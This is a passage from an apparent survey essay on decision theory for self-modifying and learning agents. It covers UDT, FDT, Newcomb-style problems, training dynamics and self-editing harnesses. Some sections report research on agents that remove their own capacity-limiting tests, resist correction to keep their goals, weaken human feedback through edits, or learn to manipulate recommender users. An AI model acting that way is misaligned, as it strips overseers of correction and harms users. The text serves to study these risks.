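Taking the earlier standpoint does not by itself coordinate the stages. In Dai's first version, UDT1.0, a program that receives an input picks the output that is best by its initial beliefs, taking into account what that output implies about its other instances. Dai assumed that these separate choices would together form the best policy, but later found a counterexample.

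Suppose someone copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each chooses A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise. Copy 1 considers what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, so both acts are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry both acts are worth $10, and copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also choose A, and then both get nothing.

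The second version, UDT1.1, compares complete maps from inputs to outputs before looking at the input:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two maps tie for best. Both copies run the same program and go through the maps in the same order, so they settle on the same one. If that is the second row, copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and each gets $10. If each had tossed a fair coin instead, they would have earned $5 each on average.

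The solution depends on the copies breaking ties the same way. If one copy's program listed the maps in a different order, copy 1 might pick the second row and copy 2 the third, and both would then choose A. A self-modifying agent could cause this problem by changing its search procedure between stages, even if every version had the same goals and chose whole policies.

*UDT1.01* explains the difference in terms of games. If the agent updated on its observations, its instances in different situations would want different things, because each would care only about its own situation. Updateless instances share one utility function, but under UDT1.0 each still changes only its own move, so they can settle on a poor equilibrium, as the stages that both press red do. UDT1.1 would compare all four combinations of red and green and press green twice. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, also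 selects an output only for the current observation, so it needs the same correction.

Choosing a policy takes a lot of computation. Suppose an agent acts for ten steps, with two possible observations and two possible acts each time. It might have to act after any of 1,023 sequences of observations, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. No shortcut works in every environment, because an environment could reward exactly one policy and punish all the others. *UDT1.01* concludes that progress requires restricting which environments the agent has to handle.

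### Acting against what the agent now knows

Policy selection sometimes requires a stage to choose an act that it knows is worse for it. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives the example of an agent that can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but can be wrong, and the agent is certain it will never face a similar situation again. Under FDT, the agent should refuse, because agents that refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz objects that this agent is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is not one of its options. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

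*A critique of functional decision theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives a more vivid example of this drawback, called *Bomb*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left is free and Right costs $100. A predictor has simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if it expected the agent to take Right. The agent can see the bomb, and knows that it will never meet anyone again or face another choice that someone has predicted. Under CDT and EDT, it should pay the $100. Under FDT, it should take Left and burn to death, because if its program took Left in this situation, the simulation would have done so too and there would be no bomb.

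MacAskill argues that this breaks a principle any decision theory should satisfy, which he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent that knows for certain what each act will bring should choose the one with the highest utility.

Defenders of FDT reply that the same principle forbids the hitchhiker to pay, since when the time comes to pay, the agent is certain that paying only costs it money. They also point out that taking Left is the better policy when judged before the prediction. Suppose the predictor errs once in a trillion cases and the agent values its life at $1 billion. Taking Left whatever it sees has an expected cost of a tenth of a cent, while a policy of paying whenever it sees the bomb costs almost $100. A third reply is that an agent that sees the bomb might be the predictor's simulation, in which case taking Left harms nobody and saves the real agent $100.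 But this changes the case, because the agent is no longer certain what its act will cause.

The first two replies show that MacAskill's principle has a drawback, and that a designer who trusted these figures would choose the policy of taking Left. But they don't give the agent facing the bomb a reason to take Left based on its present beliefs and goals. To have such a reason, the agent would have to care how well its policy does in situations it knows have not occurred.

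Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. An agent facing the blackmailer is better off paying, although FDT agents may gain over a lifetime by facing less blackmail. And if someone decided to punish FDT agents, a designer would do well not to build one. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, holds that in a fair comparison, agents may be rewarded or punished for what they choose or would choose, but not for the theory they use to choose it. This would exclude the punisher but allow the blackmailer, who cares only whether the agent will pay.

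Another of Schwarz's examples, *Procreation*, meets Greene's condition. An agent knows that having children would make it miserable, and believes that its father followed FDT and faced the same choice. It values existing, even miserably. If FDT recommended not having children, the agent would probably not exist, so FDT tells it to have them and be miserable. Causal policy selection avoids this result because the agent's policy did not cause its father's, but this means ignoring the kind of dependence that leads FDT to cooperate with a twin. Anyone who wants the agent to cooperate with its twin but not to have children needs a principled difference between the two cases.

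Schwarz would rather keep CDT and change what the agent wants. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If each cares about her clone's prison term as much as her own, staying silent is never worse. This removes the conflict between the clones but doesn't guarantee that both stay silent. Both confessing is still an equilibrium, because once one clone has confessed, they serve ten years in total whatever the other does.

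### Reasons for the earlier standpoint

A theory that judges policies from an earlier standpoint needs a reason why that standpoint has authority over the present one. Greene's answer is that rationality should not be a handicap. If two agents have the same goals, abilities, accurate beliefs and luck, the one that tends to do better is more rational. He compares decision theory to an experiment in which the experimenter can either vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, which favours taking both of Newcomb's boxes, or vary the agent's decision theory and let the prediction change with it, which favours taking one. Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about whether to vary the act or the decision theory.

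This makes sense of a designer's choice, but there can be more than one candidate for what to vary. *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* describes a case where the predictor picks a program at random and fills the box according to what that program would do. The pick may be the agent's own program, and the agent's input shows whether it is. An agent that sees a match seems to be in an ordinary Newcomb problem and should take one box. But its programmer knows that what she writes doesn't affect which program the predictor picks. Whatever the pick, a program that always takes both boxes does at least as well as one that takes a single box when the programs match, and it gets $1,000 more if the predictor picked that one-boxing program. The agent and its programmer therefore disagree, even though both judge whole policies in advance.

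An agent that chooses its policy early also chooses it with little information. The policy can include learning by prescribing different acts after different observations, but only for possibilities that the agent's initial beliefs cover. *UDT1.01* objects that UDT1.1 needs an enormous amount of information about its environment from the start, with no account of where that information comes from. A later version of the agent that discovers something the first version never imagined has either no instruction to follow or one based on a mistake.

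*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the recommendations but drops the claim that they are part of decision theory. It suggests that the agent has a separate reason to cooperate with its past self. This makes paying in town easier to accept, since most people think the hitchhiker owes the driver something. But it makes policy selection depend on what a stage values. A stage that does not care about its past self has no reason to cooperate, and an edit can remove that concern.

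### What depends logically on what

To apply FDT, an agent has to suppose that a function it computes had a different output. If the function in fact returns "two boxes", the supposition that it returns "one box" is mathematically false. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics everything follows from a false statement, so the supposition would imply that the box holds a million, that it is empty and that it holds a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares say they need a different way of reasoning from such suppositions, and treat finding one as an open problem. Schwarz adds that the details of this reasoning affect what FDT recommends. For example, an agent that supposes FDT gives a different answer in one problem has to know whether to hold fixed FDT's answers in others.

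One idea is to compare proof lengths, and treat whichever consequence has the shorter proof from a false supposition as the one that would follow if the supposition were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs an agent for which this method wrongly implies that a certain act would have earned 0, when it should clearly have earned 10.

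MacDermott and colleagues see the difficulty as one of evidence. An experimenter can estimate what an act causes by randomly assigning acts to agents. She can estimate the effects of policies in the same way, and causal policy selection requires nothing more. But nobody can yet say, even in principle, what observations would reveal the effects of changing a mathematical function.

They suggest an evidential substitute, *updateless EDT*, that avoids the problem. It chooses the policy with the best expected outcome, conditional on adopting it, so it needs only correlations between policies and outcomes. It cooperates with a twin, and unlike ordinary EDT, it takes one box when both are transparent. It also escapes a trap for EDT called *XOR blackmail*. A reliable predictor sends the agent a letter saying that either the agent's house has termites or the agent will send the predictor $100, but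 not both. The chance of termites is 1%, and they would cost the agent $10,000. An EDT agent that reads the letter pays, because paying is evidence that it has no termites.

| Policy | When the letter comes | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | When there are no termites | 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199 |
| **Refuse** | When there are termites | 0.01 × $10,000 = $100 |

An updateless evidential agent compares these costs and refuses. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate replacement for FDT, since the two seem to differ only in cases that many philosophers consider badly defined. It is the most usable of the proposals under which an agent cooperates with its twin. Its weakness for a self-modifying agent is that a newly written program may have no record of similar programs from which to estimate the correlations.

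### A theorem about choosing acts

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proves that *personal decision theory* is the best theory for a policy-maker to spread through a population if the goal is to maximize average utility. The theory itself still chooses acts, since it tells each agent to choose the act with the best causal result for that agent. Sjölander's version of CDT instead uses the average effect across the population. Suppose 60% of people are better off smoking and 40% are better off not smoking, and each gets 1 for the choice that suits them and 0 for the other. Everyone smokes under this version of CDT, so the average is 0.6, whereas under personal decision theory each person makes the choice that suits them and the average is 1.

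The proof assumes that agents have correct models of whatever they should maximise under their decision theory. For personal decision theory, this means that each agent knows exactly how much utility each act would give it. The proof also assumes that a decision theory affects utility only through the act it selects.

Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption because the predictor may respond to the agent's theory as well as to other facts about the agent. Sjölander calculates when EDT does better than CDT, given a predictor accurate enough for an EDT agent to take one box. It does better if switching an agent from CDT to EDT lowers the chance that the predictor expects it to take both boxes by more than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, any drop of more than 0.1 percentage points is enough.

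A self-modifying agent will often break both assumptions. A stage that builds a more capable successor can't know exactly what the successor will achieve. The stage's decision theory also affects later payoffs in ways other than through its own act. If the stage makes no edit, its successor inherits the theory and uses it to make further choices. Sjölander proves the theorem for single choices by agents that act independently, and leaves repeated choices and interaction for later work. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a stage should follow a policy or choose its own act.

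### Coordination through a shared identity

Choosing the best policy requires a stage to consider what every other stage might do. People seem to coordinate with their later selves with less effort. The 2026 post that described Dean, who stays up late because he distrusts tomorrow's Dean, offers a possible explanation. It conjectures that, for some kinds of agents whose stages each choose well given their beliefs, every stage can be seen as respecting a shared *identity*, or model of the self. A stage could then do what the identity requires and trust the others to do the same, without working out what they believe. For instance, a recovering alcoholic may refuse a drink because sobriety has become part of who she is, without calculating how a lapse would change her predictions about herself.

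The conjecture has not been proved yet, and the post states it precisely only for simple identities, such as an intention to repeat a fixed sequence of acts. Some evidence suggests that people can coordinate with strangers in a similar way. Greene describes an experiment, devised by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people in separate rooms win a prize if they name the same side of a coin. Random choices would match half the time, but people do much better because a large majority say "heads".

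A shared identity can also hold an agent's stages to a bad policy. The conjecture also fits the post's agent that keeps to a poor routine because it fears its successors, if distrust is the identity its stages share. In the problem with two copies, each copy would earn $10 without comparing maps if both had the habit of giving the first option to the first copy and agreed on which option came first.

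## Which equilibria training selects

An agent can acquire a habit like this through training, even if the finished program contains nothing like the formulas for CDT or EDT. A trained agent is usually a function whose adjustable numbers, its parameters, determine how likely it is to perform each act after each observation. A training procedure lets the agent act, scores the result and changes the parameters in whatever direction seems to raise the score. To find that direction, the procedure has to estimate how the score would change if the agent behaved differently, and how it makes this estimate affects how the agent's stages treat one another. A procedure that varies one act and holds everything else fixed tends to produce stages that behave like causal reasoners, while one that compares whole policies tends to produce stages that follow a common plan.

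### Two runs of gradient ascent

In the matching problem, two stages each choose A or B without knowing which stage they are. If each chooses B with probability p, the expected utility of (1 − p)² + 2p² has a slope of 6p − 2. Gradient ascent repeatedly moves p a little way in the direction in which expected utility rises. With a step size of 0.05, each step replaces p with

p + 0.05 × (6p − 2) = 1.3p − 0.1

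or with 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range. Here are two runs, one starting at p = 0.2 and the other at p = 0.5:

| Step | p, first run | Expected utility | p, second run | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.72 | 0.500 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.76 | 0.550 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.92 | 0.700 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.809 | 1.35 |
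| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.952 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 |

The runs start with almost the same expected utility, and both improve until they stop. A designer who saw only the first run would have no sign that anything was wrong. Tewolde and colleagues showed that gradient methods can stop at any CDT equilibrium, and here the starting point determines which one the learner reaches. The slope is negative below p = 1/3, so a learner that starts there ends up always choosing A. This happens a third of the time when the starting point is random. Training does rule out the equilibrium at p = 1/3, because any small disturbance moves the learner away from it.

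Forcing the learner to experiment may not help. If it has to choose B at least 10% of the time, the slope at p = 0.1 is still −1.4, so it chooses B no more often than it must. A better remedy is to train many learners from different starting points and keep the one with the highest score. This compares finished policies instead of neighbouring ones, so it would almost certainly find B. But selecting among learners can also produce cooperation between stages that the designer was trying to prevent.

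### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is about systems such as news recommenders. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can learn what its users like, or it can change its users until their clicks are easier to predict. One way to discourage this manipulation is to use a myopic learner, which is meant to optimise only the reward of the current step. Changing the users increases reward only in later steps, so a myopic learner should have no incentive to do it. Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners designed to be myopic behave that way.

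In their test, the agent cooperates or defects at each step. Its reward depends on this act and on its previous act, which it can't observe:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | ½ | 0 |

The payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma between copies, halved and then lowered by 1, and the other player is the agent's previous stage. Defecting raises the present stage's reward by ½ and lowers the next stage's by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −½ per step after the first. A learner should therefore cooperate if it values the next reward at more than half as much as the present one. A myopic learner should defect, and a learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

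The basic learner has one parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. It learns by REINFORCE, a method that adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that follows it. With a discount factor of 0, only the current reward counts. This learner almost never learned to cooperate, so it passed the test.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The score was still a single step's reward, taken from the last step before each replacement, but large populations often failed the test. Populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners, and cooperation was more common in larger populations and when replacements were more frequent.

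Selection can favour cooperation because defection raises a learner's score only briefly. A learner that starts to defect among cooperators gets ½ at first, the best score in the population. From the next step on, its own earlier defection lowers its score to −½, while the cooperators get 0. Krueger and colleagues suggested two mechanisms to explain the results and ran a separate experiment on each.

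One way training may select cooperation is through an outer process that optimises over a longer period than the learner does. In one experiment, a second REINFORCE procedure replaced population-based training as the outer process and maximised total reward over the last T steps. It produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1.

The other mechanism is correlation. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated a step ago, so cooperation tends to accompany good rewards without causing them. A learner that responds to this correlation behaves like an evidential reasoner. Under EDT, a stage that maximizes only its present reward should cooperate when its act is more than 75% likely to match the previous one, the same threshold as for two copies.

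To isolate this mechanism, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with no outer process and a discount factor of 0. This learner tracks the average reward that followed each act and usually chooses the act with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs it came to cooperate most of the time, often at a rate of 80–90%. While the learner mostly cooperates, an occasional defection gets a reward of ½, which raises the average for defecting until the learner switches. Most defections then follow another defection and get −½, so the average falls and the learner switches back. This pattern persisted after 50,000 steps. But the learner always learned to defect unless the experimenters gave it an artificial memory of a bad defection and started it as if it had just cooperated.

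The remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners around several copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates in one copy has moved to another by the next step, so a competitor gets the benefit. In most settings, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the basic learner, but with 10 learners and a replacement after every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. None of the Q-learners came to cooperate most of the time.

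Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and seeing articles they liked made users more loyal. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training changed interests more only when accuracy was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping was unsuitable here because the copies of the user population became different from one another, so the best recommendations for one copy could be wrong for another.

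These experiments used very small learners and date from 2020, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the results show that a discount factor of 0 is not enough to make an agent's stages ignore one another's interests. A process that chooses which versions survive can reward a stage for helping its successors even if the stage's own learning rule doesn't. Whether cooperation between stages is good also depends on whose interests count. Every stage after the first does better if all of them cooperate, but in the news service the corresponding behaviour is manipulating the users.

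### Learning when the environment responds to the policy

The environment may respond to what an agent is disposed to do as well as to what it has done. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a trial randomly assigns each car to drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and finds that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the extra travel time. Careful cars then go into wide use, and other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut them off. Journeys now take longer than they did in the trial, which measured the effects of single acts but not other drivers' response to the policy.

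Bell and colleagues study how *value-based* learners behave in such environments. These learners estimate the future reward from each act and come to choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability x, and the predictor, who knows this policy, fills the opaque box with the same probability. Taking one box yields 10x on average and taking both yields 10x + 5. The whole policy is therefore worth

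x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

The best policy is to always take one box, which yields 10. But at any given x the learner finds that taking both boxes yields 5 more, so it takes both boxes increasingly often. Its average reward falls towards 5, even though each version of the learner improves on the last by its own estimates.

In general, if a learner keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, it can only settle on a *ratifiable* policy. Every act that such a policy uses is the best available one, given that the agent follows the policy. This extends the condition for a CDT equilibrium to environments that respond to the policy. In the matching problem, the ratifiable policies are the same three as the CDT equilibria, so a value-based learner can also get stuck at A. A learner that stops exploring can settle on other policies, including always taking one box, because it may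 never find out that another act gives a higher reward.

A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment's response varies smoothly with the policy, but a learner may never reach one. In one example, Death chooses between Damascus and Aleppo with the same probabilities as the agent, who gets a reward of 10 for avoiding him. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes the act with the highest estimated reward, except in rare experiments, never mixes its acts evenly, so its policy never settles.

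Learners that randomise more gradually can do better, such as a *softmax* learner, which gives similar probabilities to acts with similar estimates. In a variant where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, a softmax learner reliably found that policy as long as its randomness declined slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which such a learner almost surely never settles. In some games, even the long-run frequencies of the acts may never settle. One candidate is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays with the agent's own probabilities, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. In simulations, learners that followed their highest estimate moved between the three acts in ever longer cycles.

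A learner's choice in Newcomb's problem also depends on what the predictor forecasts and whether the learner assigns values to acts or to complete policies. If the predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, a learner that averages the rewards for each act learns to take one box, as EDT recommends. A learner that assigns values to complete policies would also learn to take one box when the predictor responds to the policy.

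Methods that adjust the policy directly are not automatically safe. The slope of 5 + 5x is 5, so true gradient ascent would learn to take one box. REINFORCE gives each act credit only for the reward that followed it, so on average it estimates the slope as

10x − (10x + 5) = −5

and moves towards taking both. It misses the effect of x on the predictor, which adds 10 to the slope. In the matching problem, by contrast, REINFORCE estimates the slope correctly if it credits both choices with the agent's total payoff, because p affects the payoff only through those two choices. A learner of this kind would also take one box if the predictor ran a copy of it and the training procedure credited the copy's choice with the real agent's reward.

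Researchers have begun to build alternatives. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements an agent that considers a set of possible probability distributions and maximizes its lowest expected reward across them. The implementation covers Newcomb-like problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, which are still far simpler than the traffic a self-driving car faces.

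### The decision theory behind the score

Developers train language models partly on scores for their answers, and whoever assigns a score may have to estimate the answer's consequences. Oesterheld (2019) analysed agents that maximise a score from an overseer who rewards them according to expected utility. The agent's behaviour then depends on both the decision theory it uses to choose the act with the best expected score and the one the overseer uses to calculate what the act is worth. Which theory describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation.

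Newcomb's problem illustrates the difference. Suppose the overseer scores the agent's choice before anyone opens the opaque box. She scores taking one box higher if she uses evidential decision theory, and taking both higher if she uses causal decision theory. In either case, the agent makes the choice she scores higher, even if its own decision theory recommends the other. But if she opens the box first and scores the money the agent actually gets, the agent's choice depends on its own decision theory instead of hers.

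It can therefore be hard to tell which decision theory a language model follows, or whether it follows one at all. The text it learned from presumably includes arguments for taking one box in Newcomb's problem and for taking both. If it defends one choice when asked, it may be repeating a philosopher's argument, so its answer is weak evidence of how it would act when something depended on the choice. A better test would keep the causal consequences of the model's acts the same while varying how closely other agents' predictions or choices match what it does. This variation should change an evidential reasoner's choices but not a causal reasoner's. Even then, training might have given the model different habits for different kinds of problem.

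### Errors that grow from stage to stage

Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification is harmless for a realistic agent that optimises perfectly. A trained agent will be imperfect, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* examines which imperfections become dangerous when an agent can edit itself. The paper compares an agent that doesn't always choose the best act with perfect optimisers whose utility function, beliefs or discount factor are slightly wrong.

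Suppose the agent's first choice, including the successor it installs, may fall short of the best by at most ε in expected discounted utility. A loss of δ at step t reduces the agent's initial estimate by only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ, where γ is the discount factor. The initial tolerance of ε therefore allows a later loss of up to

ε/γᵗ⁻¹

until this reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most the agent could possibly lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limits on the expected loss from each step onward are:

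| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice up to 0.01 short of the best** | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 10 |
| **Utility function wrong by up to 0.01 per step** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01** | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

By step 67 the agent may lose everything it could still have gained. Its first version might install a successor that works well for 66 steps and then fails completely, because the first version gives little weight to a failure so far in the future. Greater precision only postpones this. If ε is 100 times smaller, the limit on the loss reaches 10 at step 111 instead of step 67. An agent that can't edit itself and stays within 0.01 of the best choice at every step doesn't deteriorate.

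Errors of knowledge don't grow through self-modification. A perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function or belief has no reason to install a successor that does worse by that same function or belief. The same holds for an agent that discounts the future too heavily. In all these cases self-modification doesn't increase the possible loss, but nothing in the model corrects the original error either.

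The exponential growth is a worst case, and an actual agent's errors might partly cancel out. The model also has no humans who could notice the decline and intervene. A late failure hardly matters to the designer if she cares as little about the distant future as the discount factor implies, but it is a serious problem if she added discounting only to make planning easier. In that case, a short planning horizon is itself a risk, because the errors grow faster when the agent discounts more heavily.

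### Edits that make later learning harder

A stage may also damage its successors because it has too little data to judge an edit. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this problem the *utility–learning tension* in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. An edit that improves an agent's score on the data it has can make it less able to learn from new data.

For example, an agent might classify points on a line by whether a polynomial is positive or negative there, and raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. With 20 data points, a polynomial of degree 19 can reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. A perfect fit then doesn't show that the polynomial will classify the next point correctly, even though each stage that raised the degree may have improved the score by doing so.

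Wang and colleagues measure the capacity of a set of predictors by its VC dimension, the largest number of data points that the set can label in every possible way. Their main theorem is that the agent is guaranteed to learn well from enough data, whatever process generates the data, if and only if the set of all predictors it could reach through its own editing rule has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because every version could use just one predictor while the versions together covered all possible labellings.

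One proposed safeguard accepts an edit only if it improves performance on separate validation data by a set margin and the new predictors belong to a family whose capacity the designer limited before seeing that data. With high probability, each accepted edit then lowers the true error rate by at least some amount τ, which limits the number of edits. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best possible rate is 10% and τ is 1%, the agent can make at most 20 edits.

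The guarantee depends on the agent leaving these tests alone. A stage that could score higher without the capacity limit has a reason to remove it. Wang and colleagues suggest making the tests unchangeable, enforcing them from outside or protecting them with a further test, but they don't claim to solve the regress in which each safeguard needs another.

The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every possible source of data. Large neural networks often learn well with more capacity than such guarantees would permit, so an agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee but may still learn. The result that an agent will add capacity without end assumes a utility function that directly rewards capacity. The more realistic danger is an agent that edits itself until it passes a fixed set of tests and then does badly on anything else.

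*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), a later position paper, applies the idea to human correction. It defines an agent as *teachable* if it can still learn from corrections after any edits it is allowed to make. Suppose an agent learns from both task rewards and human feedback, and each of its edits halves the weight of the feedback. After ten edits, the feedback would have about a thousandth of its original weight, but the agent might still perform its tasks well and pass its usual tests.

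The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues resists correction because it wants to keep its goals. An agent could also become less teachable without wanting to keep its goals, if its edits happened to make feedback less effective. The evidence for this is still limited. The paper includes a small synthetic study in which competence stayed almost the same while corrections lost influence, but it does not claim to confirm the effect in deployed systems.

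### How closely present systems fit

The clearest current examples of self-modification are agents that edit the software around a language model. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes such an agent at step k as

Aₖ = (M, Cₖ)

where M is the language model and Cₖ contains its prompts, its tools and the code that organises its work. The agent receives material about its failures and proposes a change to Cₖ. Once adopted, a valid change persists. Each version of the agent thus helps to write the next, much as a stage does in the intrapersonal game.

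The underlying model M is frozen, so all stages share it, and an edit can change the agent's instructions and tools but not M's parameters. A stage also doesn't fully control its successor, because candidates go through a performance evaluation. The evaluation therefore also influences how stages treat one another, as in population-based training. If it measures results over many tasks, it may favour edits that help later versions, even if the stage that proposes them is only trying to fix its latest failure.

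A stage also does not have to work out what its successors will do. Backward induction may predict which edits survive if the evaluation is good enough, but this does not show that the language model reasons that way when it proposes them.

The theory also assumes that the tasks users bring don't depend on which version of the agent they are using. This makes versions easier to compare, but it excludes users who learn how the agent behaves and change their requests, as the drivers around the careful cars changed their driving. If users adapt, an edit that does well in testing may do worse once they know about it.

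Imperfect recall may fit today's systems better than deliberate self-modification does, since many instances of one language model can work at the same time without sharing memories. These instances can face a problem much like the matching problem even if none of them can edit anything.

A language model that helps people build its successor is further from the intrapersonal game. It may write code or produce training data, but a new training run sets the successor's parameters, so the model can influence the successor but not specify it. People are also players, with their own goals, as long as they decide which contributions to use and whether to release the successor. The more of these decisions they delegate to the current model, the closer it comes to being a stage that chooses its successor.

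## Design choices that prevent inefficient equilibria

People who design an agent, or who decide which of its edits to keep, can prevent many inefficient outcomes. The right design choice depends on what causes the inefficiency, and some choices have much better support than others.

| Cause | Design choice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| **Stages have different preferences** | One fixed utility function and consistent discounting | Proved for agents that optimise perfectly |
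| **Stages can't tell themselves apart** | Memory, position labels or a shared random signal | Proved in simple models |
| **A learner is stuck in a poor equilibrium** | Training the joint policy on whole episodes, from several starting points | Tested on small problems |
| **Predictors or copies respond to the agent's rule** | A policy settled before the prediction or copying | Proved in simple cases |
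| **Predictors or copies respond to the agent's rule** | A decision rule that counts the dependence | Proposed, with partial proofs |
| **Small optimisation errors grow** | Limits on edits and a test before each one | Mostly proposed |

### Shared preferences and consistent discounting

If stages have different preferences, the designer can give them all the same utility function and have each stage use it to judge the future its edits would produce. Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfect optimiser of this kind doesn't harm itself. The stages must also discount consistently, meaning they all weigh any two future dates in the same ratio.

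Consistent discounting stops an agent's stages from disagreeing about whether later stages should invest, but it doesn't make the agent patient. In the four-stage investment problem, each stage could invest 3 to gain 4 one period later, but none did, because each valued all future payoffs at half, however distant. If the stages instead discount by 10% per period, each expects −3 + 0.9 × 4 = 0.6 from investing, so they all invest. If they discount by 50% per period, none invests, but no stage wants its successors to invest either.

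The limits on an imperfect agent's losses in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* show that patience also has a drawback. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a small initial error could grow until the agent lost everything by step 67. With a factor of 0.99 and an error that is the same share of the highest possible total, this takes until step 689. But if the agent's probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the limit on its loss from about 17% of the total to 99.5%. A patient agent relies more on its beliefs about the distant future, where small errors have had time to build up.

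A fixed utility function also preserves the designer's mistakes, because the agent has a reason to resist correction. The designer could let people revise the function later, but then the agent's successive versions may have different goals again.

### Memory, labels and shared signals

A single agent can always ignore what it remembers, so memory never lowers the best payoff available to it. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures how much memory can raise that payoff. For the absent-minded driver, memory raises it from 4/3 to 4.

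Position labels give an agent less information than memory does, but they are sometimes enough for it to succeed. In one example, an agent must choose Left for the first half of n rounds and Right for the rest, and any mistake ends the game with no payoff. If it can't tell the rounds apart, its best strategy is to toss a fair coin each time, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, or one in 1,024 over ten rounds. Labeling each round with its number would guarantee success. In another example, the agent sees one of n symbols, chosen at random, and must name it immediately and again later. If it has forgotten the symbol by then, it succeeds with probability 1/n, even if the second round is labeled.

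Berker and colleagues proved that forgetting lowers a lone agent's best payoff only if the agent can lose track of which choice it is facing or if chance events affect the game. Otherwise, a fixed plan determines what the agent will have done, so it has nothing useful to remember. They also proved that choosing the most valuable memories to add is NP-hard when the number of added memories is limited.

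Memory doesn't remove every bad equilibrium. In the matching problem, suppose the second stage can see what the first one chose, and the agent's policy is to choose A first and then A again whatever it sees. The first stage expects no payoff from choosing B, and the second stage never sees a B. The policy is therefore both a CDT and an EDT equilibrium, even though a second stage that did see a B would do better to match it. Berker and colleagues found that memory can also create such an equilibrium in a problem that had none without it.

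One way to prevent inefficient equilibria is to test a policy against slight variants of itself, in which every act has some small chance of occurring. Each successive version of the agent then has to choose well even in situations that the policy would normally avoid. Only optimal policies pass this test if the agent remembers everything, but a suboptimal policy can pass if the agent forgets some things.

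A shared random signal helps stages that must act alike without being predictable. The forgetful penalty taker scores only if two choices of side match and the goalkeeper guesses wrong. Tossing a separate coin for each choice succeeds a quarter of the time. If both choices follow a single toss that the goalkeeper can't see, the penalty taker scores half the time. Tewolde and colleagues note that the signal in such strategies amounts to a form of memory, because the later choice needs access to the same result as the earlier one.

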